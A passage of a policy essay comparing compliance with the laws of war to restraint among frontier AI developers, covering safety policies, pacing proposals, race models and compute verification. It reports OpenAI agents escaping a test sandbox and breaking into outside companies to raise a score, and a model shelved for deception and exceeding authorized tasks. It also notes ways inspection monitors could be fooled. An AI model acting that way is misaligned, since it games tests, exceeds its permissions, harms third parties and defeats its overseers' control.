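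The same was true in 2026. American officials described the attack on Iran as "major combat operations", and both sides told the Security Council that they were acting under Article 51. On 13 April the United States announced a blockade of Iranian ports. A blockade is an act of war with its own legal rules. Britain, by contrast, enforced only an exclusion zone around the Falklands in 1982. The United States would hardly have used the word "blockade" if it had wanted to avoid the law of naval warfare, so conceding that the law applied cannot have been a major concern in Washington.

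Iran broke several rules that apply whether or not war is declared. Its drones hit a gas complex in Abu Dhabi and a hotel in Dubai, although the United Arab Emirates had not attacked it. It mined the Strait of Hormuz without taking the precautions that a 1907 convention requires, and the International Maritime Organization recorded 21 attacks on merchant ships from countries outside the war. Khachatryan interprets the conduct of both sides as self-help by states that no longer expected the Security Council to act.

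The lack of formalities more clearly affected how the fighting stopped and restarted. A ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum. On 7 July, Iran struck three tankers, and the United States bombed Iran the same night and declared the ceasefire over. Khachatryan argues that the ceasefire had legally ended the original attack, so new force needed a new attack to justify it. In *Where Have All the Peace Treaties Gone?*, Fazal (2013) worries that without formal endings nobody will know whether a war is over. A side that treats a truce as a pause in the same war has less to explain when it resumes fighting. In *Is War in Decline?*, Fazal (2025) concludes that laws and norms have changed how states present war more than whether they fight it.

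### Lessons for treaty design

Fazal's evidence shows a long decline in the formalities of war but does not establish that stricter law caused it. The incentive she describes remains plausible, and treaty drafters can weaken it. The 1949 Conventions did so by making obligations depend on whether fighting occurs, not on what governments call it. This works best if an outside body can determine when the conditions are met. In 2026 the Security Council could not act as a neutral judge because the United States, which holds a veto, was one of the warring states.

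Drafters can also offer benefits for admitting that the law applies. The 1856 rules gave navies privileges in return for limits. Rebel groups still see a similar bargain in the laws of war. Secessionists, who want other states to recognise them, often publicize their compliance and spare civilians more than other rebels do. One study that Fazal cites found 15 times as many peace treaties in civil wars since 1950, although the number of civil wars only tripled. States already have recognition, so the same rules offer them less.

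Fazal proposes bringing soldiers back into drafting the laws of war. In a review of *Wars of Law*, Jo (2019), who compiled the compliance data with Morrow, calls this a first step but asks whether the law's benefits, such as more careful targeting, already outweigh the evasion it provokes. If they do, easing the rules to win back declarations would do more harm than good. Soldiers would probably write rules that armies would more readily acknowledge, but American military interests helped to keep limits on bombing out of the 1949 Conventions.

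## Do AI developers tie their restraint to that of rivals?

No treaty limits how fast anyone may develop frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. Instead, the companies that build these models have written their own safety policies, which list the tests and safeguards they require before they train or release a more dangerous model. A company can rewrite its policy, and no rival has to copy it. Three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have all had to consider what they would do if a competitor went ahead with fewer safeguards.

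### Rivals in the safety policies

In April 2025, in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Otherwise, under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly for European law, confirms that the older framework stays in use.

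Critics, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, objected to the clause at once (Fortune, 2025). To see the danger, suppose five companies each run a 1 per cent yearly risk of causing a catastrophe with full safeguards and 4 per cent without. If all five are careful, the combined risk is about 4.9 per cent. If one drops its safeguards, it rises to 7.8 per cent. A second company could then loosen its safeguards until its own risk was 3.5 per cent, still safer than the rival, and add 2.3 points to the combined risk. If all four remaining companies did so, the combined risk would reach nearly 17 per cent. OpenAI's conditions prevent this only if OpenAI itself judges a 2.3-point increase to be meaningful.

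Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) says that some safeguards lose much of their value unless all developers apply them, and that the company's own adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Protection against theft is the clearest case, because a thief will target the company with the weakest security. In its announcement, Google DeepMind called it vital that all frontier developers work together towards heightened security. The company has since tightened its own requirements anyway. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis of the April 2026 version, it now requires defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups for models that could be misused. The analysis adds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

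Anthropic changed its position the most. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, it promised to pause the training of a more capable model until the required security was in place, and to withdraw a released model if it could find no adequate interim protection. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower the requirements if another developer crossed the same threshold without equivalent safeguards and so endangered the world.

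Anthropic rewrote the policy with effect from 24 February 2026. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes a collective action problem. Society cares about the total risk from all developers, so if one pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic accepts that this has not yet happened. It now separates what it expects to do regardless of others from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. For AI that could automate research, for example, it promises security research, close monitoring of its own development and published risk reports. It recommends that the whole industry be able to stop even top-tier states from stealing such models.

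An appendix ties three further commitments to competitors. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
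| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their safeguards, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a competitor that has such a model and guards it badly, the situation a race is most likely to produce. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. But this freedom gives rivals no assurance that it will pause. Applying the second row also requires good information about other companies' safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it will often have to use its best judgement.

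### Calls for everyone to slow down

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

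A week later, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI backed the idea in similarly conditional terms, saying it expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offering to contribute to work led by the US government (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

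Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further on 12 September. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps, and each needs more partners than the one before:

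- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some of this is legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
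- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed the same day on the need for a slower pace. Their statements were social media posts and were not binding. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) calls such agreement rare but notes that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

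On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model could help to build the next. Amodei also wants a way to slow frontier AI development as a whole. He suggested capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, but prefers to block new training or releases until safeguards catch up, because a company could then resume by making its technology safer.

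Amodei rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He asks the United States to seek agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls on the country. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers the worry about China by arguing that there are other ways to restrain it and that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

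David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage, Axios reported in December. The charge has some force for audits and embedded evaluators, which would take a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's, but less for the waiting period, which would hold back the leader while others caught up. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws than the federal one in most areas, and would not shield companies that follow the rules from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points. A rule can serve a company's interests and still be good, so the charge is a better reason to examine each proposal than to reject them all.

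### Restraint that did not wait for rivals

Companies have also held back without any agreement. Altman said the July breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. In late September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether an AI system acts as its developers intend, and the Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

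OpenAI did not make that decision depend on what any competitor did. The decision also suited the company, since customers have little use for an agent that deceives them and another escape two months after the first would have been very damaging. OpenAI released a successor in November, so the decision probably cost it weeks of sales. An outsider can't tell how much of the decision came from concern for the public.

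Anthropic announced its own delays in the November essay, but press reports of them differ. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company postponed a model's release by six weeks. Nolan reports that it pushed back the training of its next generation by at least six weeks. In the passages Johnson quotes, Amodei describes pausing the general release of new models until the filters against misuse improve, and limiting the internal use of one model. The reports may therefore concern several measures that the company took together. Anthropic could extend the delay if it is disappointed with its progress by January. It will also try out a 14-day waiting period, about a fifth as long as the one Amodei wants the law to require.

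Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Its shares, which had begun trading earlier that month, rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement.

Amodei's "Race to the Top" strategy would predict roughly this. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a company can gain from restraint before any rival matches it. But restraint that depends on these gains may end when they do, and Johnson reads the essay as a sign that Anthropic would not hold back alone while competitors overtook it.

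All of these delays lasted weeks, or may last a few months, and they involved models that the company itself thought unready or poorly protected. They are good evidence that a developer will fix its own product before selling it, but much weaker evidence that one would give up its place at the frontier to slow the pace of development.

### The case for slowing down alone

Some critics think a company should slow down regardless of what its rivals do. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke at the protest. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

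Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, argues that Anthropic cannot pull others towards better practices without also pulling them towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks this is a bad trade. Amodei concedes, as Mowshowitz points out, that a company can still set an example from second place, though less powerfully, and this weakens the main reason for staying in front.

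The critics' argument holds even if no other company accepts it. If a company cannot control the model it is training, a careless rival does not make that model safer, and two uncontrolled models are worse than one. Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he does not make this depend on what competitors do. He and his critics therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous the models are.

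They also disagree about what a pause by one company would achieve. Suppose a company leads its nearest rival by two months and stops for six. The rival catches up after two months, so the frontier arrives two months later, and the company resumes four months behind. That delay is a small gain for losing the lead to a developer that may be less careful. The delay would be longer if the rival had been copying the leader's methods or racing because the leader raced, and Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic commits in an appendix to delaying on its own when it has a clear lead, so it accepts the critics' conclusion in that one case. Nobody has measured how much rivals slow down when a leader does.

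### What governments have offered

The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments at home. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September 2026, under which the companies accept internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. The accord deals with how companies supervise their work and does not commit the United States to match limits that China accepts.

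The American and Chinese governments have done less to link their restraint. Amodei praises the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. That limits one use of AI but not its development. The Institute for Progress, an American policy group, recommends using the two countries' AI dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of verifying them.

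China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain always under human control, and it opposed exclusive groups and supply restrictions that hold back other countries' AI. Export controls are such a restriction. Amodei's proposal would ask China to accept limits on its AI development while the United States continued to deny it advanced chips. Anthropic defends the controls by arguing that democracies must lead in AI and now have a substantial lead in computing power. The controls may be sound strategy, but they give Beijing little reason to slow down unless its leaders independently come to fear losing control of AI.

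Britain has proposed the broadest agreement. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these headings limits the pace of development. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, although a parliamentary committee asked for such a law in September. Britain has not, however, refused to act until others do.

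## Does the evidence from war carry over to AI development?

No proposal for slowing AI has become a binding agreement between states, so nobody can test whether two rivals that joined such an agreement would restrain each other, as armies seem to have done. The findings on war are still a guide where AI development shares the conditions behind them. People who study AI races mostly compare them with the nuclear arms race, so the parallels here with the laws of war are inferences, and several do not hold.

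### Who can break a rule, and who would notice

Armies complied best with rules that few people were able to break, such as the ban on gas. Frontier AI is similar in this respect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts AI work as large-scale if it occupies thousands of specialised chips for several months. Few organisations can afford that, and they would be unlikely to do it without their leaders' approval. A rival that discovered a forbidden training run could therefore be fairly sure that somebody senior had ordered it.

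Governments seldom used gas in war, but when they did, they tended to use it heavily. If AI developers behave similarly, breaches of an agreement would be rare but large.

Central control weakens once a model exists. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it, and Baker and colleagues leave such small-scale use largely outside their proposals, though they acknowledge that it may also be dangerous. AI agents can also do things that nobody ordered, as OpenAI's did when they broke into other companies in July 2026, so rivals may have to ask whether a violation was policy, as armies do. To help rivals judge whether a government was behind a breach by one of its companies, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report breaches, so that reporting would be a sign of innocence and silence a sign of complicity.

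Violations are harder to detect in AI development than in most of war. The victims of a battlefield violation usually know about it at once, but a forbidden training run may have no victims while it lasts, and perhaps nobody outside the company knows of it. Prison camps are a closer comparison, because the captor controls what outsiders see unless it admits neutral visitors.

Anthropic has promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Such evaluators could do for AI companies what visitors to prisoner-of-war camps did for states at war. They would also tend to make open companies look worse than closed ones, because outsiders can record only the incidents they see. Camp visits may likewise have made states that had ratified the treaty look worse than states that had not.

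### One race with two sets of payoffs

Whether seeing the rival's conduct would help depends on how each side would want to respond. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a cautious pace or a faster one that neglects safety, without knowing the other's choice. In the model, one of them is certain to succeed first.

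Suppose that coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first and can expect 6. If only one races, it has a 75 per cent chance, so it can expect 8 and its cautious rival 4. Racing by either country also imposes a cost on both, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the system. The table shows what one country can expect after subtracting that cost:

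| | Cost 1, rival cautious | Cost 1, rival races | Cost 3, rival cautious | Cost 3, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This country is cautious | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| This country races | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

When the cost is 1, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival is cautious, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 5 each, although both could have had 6 by being cautious. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and inspection cannot solve it in a single play, because a country with perfect proof that its rival was being cautious would still race.

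When the cost is 3, each country prefers caution if the other is cautious (a payoff of 6 against 5) and racing if the other races (3 against 1), so mutual caution and mutual racing are both equilibria. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and argue that a race to superintelligence is one. Observing the rival now matters a great deal, because a country should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. If it thinks its rival equally likely to race or hold back, it can expect 4 from racing and 3.5 from caution, so it races.

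Inspections need not be very good to make that difference. Suppose an inspection never accuses an honest country but catches only 60 per cent of cheats. A country that was 50 per cent sure its rival was honest would be 71 per cent sure after a clean report, which is enough. A country could even stop alone if its rival could check that it had, because the rival's best reply would be to stop as well. But with a cost of 1, the rival's best reply would be to take the 7.

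In this model, the confidence a country needs equals its gain from racing alone, before subtracting the shared cost, divided by that cost. The gain here is 2, so if the cost were 10, the country would need to be only 20 per cent sure. Belief in a grave common danger can therefore replace some of the inspection that rivals would otherwise need.

The version with the higher cost works like Morrow's battlefield model, so a treaty could help there just by changing expectations. In the version with the lower cost, the treaty would also need some means of punishment.

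### How dangerous would racing have to be?

Most breaches of the laws of war do not endanger the violator directly. An army that shoots prisoners, for example, suffers only if somebody responds. Gas was a partial exception because the wind could blow it back, as happened to British troops at Loos in 1915. AI rivals have a reason for restraint that enemies at war seldom have, because a developer could lose control of its own system.

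Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, estimate how strong that reason must be. In their model, a state either races, with a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control if it wins, or pauses to make its work safe, which lowers its chance of coming first. The choice depends on the ratio of the harm from losing control to the benefit of winning safely. If the rivals are evenly matched, luck plays only a small part and the winner takes everything, both race when this ratio is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to do so, and above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the prize, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

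An uneven contest can be worse. Suppose one state has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both behave alike. Between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader does best to pause and the laggard does best to race, because the leader's pause gives the laggard its only real chance of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It resembles the position of the lone ratifier in war, whose restraint gives the enemy an opening. It also complicates Amodei's idea that a large American lead leaves room for caution, because the same lead gives China more reason to try to catch up while the United States is being cautious.

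A forum post from August 2026, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 per cent chance of it is enough to make mutual restraint stable. At the 15 per cent chance used by Roussel and colleagues, catastrophe would have to be 5.7 times as bad, compared with 1.6 times in their model. The thresholds differ mainly because a country that stops in the post's model gives up the prize, whereas a country that pauses in the other model may still win it later. On these figures, rivals should find it much easier to agree on a delay than on a permanent ban.

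All of these models depend on what leaders believe. Soldiers on both sides of the Western Front had seen what gas did, but no government has lost control of a superintelligent system. If one country puts the cost of racing at 3 and the other at 1, the sceptical country races, and the worried one, knowing this, races too. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same view of the danger, and list this as a limitation of their model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation, but the rivals would again have to recognise those risks.

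Roussel and colleagues think that concern is growing, and cite the American executive order on AI safety of October 2023 and the summit at Bletchley Park that followed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so that part of their evidence now counts against their view. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reported that the major powers were beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks.

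It is also uncertain whether both powers are racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that only Washington appears to promote the idea of a race to superintelligence. If so, and if both governments think the danger is high, the United States could be racing because it has misjudged its rival. Better information could correct that mistake.

### Retaliation and the time it takes

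A government that breaks the laws of war can expect the enemy to respond in kind. Responding in kind is awkward in AI development, because a country that punishes cheating by racing also increases the danger to itself. Abraham and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that a single racing country creates all of the danger, so retaliating adds none.

Suppose instead that one racer lowers both sides' payoffs by 1 and a second lowers them by a further 3. If both race, each gets 2. A country that stays cautious while the other races gets 3, so it does better not to retaliate. Knowing this, the other country races and gets 7. The threat of retaliation is therefore less credible the more danger retaliation would add.

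Other replies avoid this. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls and the withdrawal of security guarantees, as well as cyber or military attacks, which carry dangers of their own. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. The evidence that allies and trading partners can restrain the killing of civilians gives such threats some support, but it concerns pressure from states outside the war. China may see a trade threat from the United States as part of their rivalry, and the United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it has less left to withhold.

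Retaliation in kind can still work if the contest lasts long enough. Abraham and colleagues also model a race of many rounds, in any of which AGI may arrive. Both countries agree to be cautious, but if either races once, both race from then on. In one version, racing lowers each side's payoff by 1. Leaving aside any profits made before AGI arrives, a country that cheats loses 1, because AGI will now come out of a race, and gains 2 if AGI arrives before the other side responds. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving that soon is above 50 per cent.

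If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any month, it has a 47 per cent chance of arriving within six months and a 52 per cent chance within seven. An agreement not to race can survive if each side would discover the other's racing within six months, but not if discovery takes seven. Repeated play and quick detection can therefore solve a Prisoner's Dilemma that no inspection could solve in a single play.

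These numbers rest on assumptions that favor restraint. In the model, a side that cheats keeps no lead after the other side responds, and racing does not make AGI arrive sooner. In practice, six months of secret work might give one side a lead that its rival never makes up, especially if the new models speed up the next round of research. Abraham and colleagues also find that cooperation is harder to sustain when racing brings higher profits in the meantime.

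Morrow's model of war has the same weak point when one side is close to victory. Armies have usually had time to respond to a breach, since the second side often committed its own within days. AI rivals might take months to notice a breach, at a point that some of them believe is near the end of the contest.

### How inspectors might check

Even a promising agreement may therefore depend on detection, as Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* also argues. Baker and colleagues divide the task in two. Inspectors must confirm that the AI work a country declares is what it says it is, and that no undeclared work is going on, either in known data centres or in hidden ones. They describe six methods that could each cover the whole task:

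| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | What each chip has been doing | Inspectors may not trust the chips' suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on the traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether total computing matches the declarations | Small violations can hide in the margin of error |
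| Whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites, without the rival's consent | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

Verification methods that rely on people need little new technology. Google DeepMind named 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, and OpenAI named 287 for GPT-4, so a project of that size would be hard to keep secret. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could use a small, carefully watched team, and that AI may reduce how many people such work needs.

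A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would combine whistleblowers with inspections of suspect sites and each side's own intelligence. According to its notes, people on a secret project may fear what they are building and report it. AI employees seem more likely to do this than soldiers are to report their comrades, since many have already signed the public letter on pacing. But these employees spoke openly in a democracy, and exposing a state secret under an authoritarian government would be far more dangerous.

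Counting chips could also begin quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none leave. It favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites, so several centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together do forbidden work. One remedy would be to connect chips in groups of, say, 128 and limit the flow of data in and out of each group. The limit would allow enough data through to answer users' questions but too little for efficient large-scale training.

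Laboratory work on sensors has made progress. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the electric current that an AI chip drew while it was idle, training a model or running one. He fitted a monitor using only data from the permitted work, then tried five ways of disguising training. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time segments that contained training. When an operator alternated between training and permitted work, the monitor detected all 188 attempts, with a typical delay of three seconds.

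That is impressive, but the monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate per chip, a centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore most single alarms, as a forgiving army overlooks some apparent violations, and a patient cheat might exploit that. Kimpson also found that an operator could corrupt the method by secretly training a model while inspectors were recording examples of permitted work. The monitor then treated training as normal and could miss it without any sign of a fault.

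### What inspections would still miss

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the reports. He argues that companies could evade almost any other limit by doing the forbidden work on chips that auditors do not monitor. He also warns against restricting only training runs, because companies would keep improving their methods in smaller experiments and could make a sudden leap once the restriction ended.

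Such audits have margins of error too. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give the example of a company that cuts the share of computing it uses to make models more capable from 66 to 20 per cent. They argue that a basic audit could not reliably verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's computing, it could really be using 26 per cent when held to 20, almost a third more than allowed.

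Definitions may cause as much trouble as verification instruments. Auditors must decide whether an experiment counts as safety research or capability research, and many experiments could serve both. Germany exploited a similar gap in definitions when it released gas from cylinders at Ypres. Baker and colleagues add that even a perfectly verified limit on computing may not prevent the harm it targets. Scher and Thiergart note that the science of testing what models can do is still young.

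The most sweeping rules are the easiest to check. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes two milder options. Inspectors could confirm that computers only run approved models and train nothing, or that training stays within agreed limits, which is harder to check but would let some development continue. A government that fears falling permanently behind may accept only the second option.

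### Companies, governments and the missing standard

Within one country, rules for AI developers have an advantage over the laws of war, because a law can bind every developer at once and no company has to trust its competitors. A government should also be able to detect violations easily enough to police the rule fully, as in Morrow's model of military discipline, because a handful of companies is easier to watch than an army. But a government that wants its companies to win may not look closely.

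The evidence from war is less encouraging for AI rivals in different countries. Morrow's main result concerns enemies that had both ratified the same treaty, whereas AI rivals have no shared agreement, only each company's own safety policy. By analogy with a state that ratifies a treaty its enemy has not, such a policy should do little to restrain a rival, even if it improves the conduct of the company that wrote it.

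Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a dialogue on AI between the United States and China that came out of the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in May 2026. Beijing announced it as a formal outcome, but Washington had issued no parallel statement, so the dialogue is a weak basis for shared expectations.

Any instruments would also have to satisfy both sides, because a government will not trust a monitor that its rival could have tampered with. Some Chinese researchers also want evidence. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, argues that outsiders should not have to take a developer's records on trust, and that modern cryptography can prove what a system did without revealing its model or data. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes Chinese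 and Western authors, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. It finds that some methods are more mature than others and that a practical arrangement will need more testing and the involvement of public authorities and industry.
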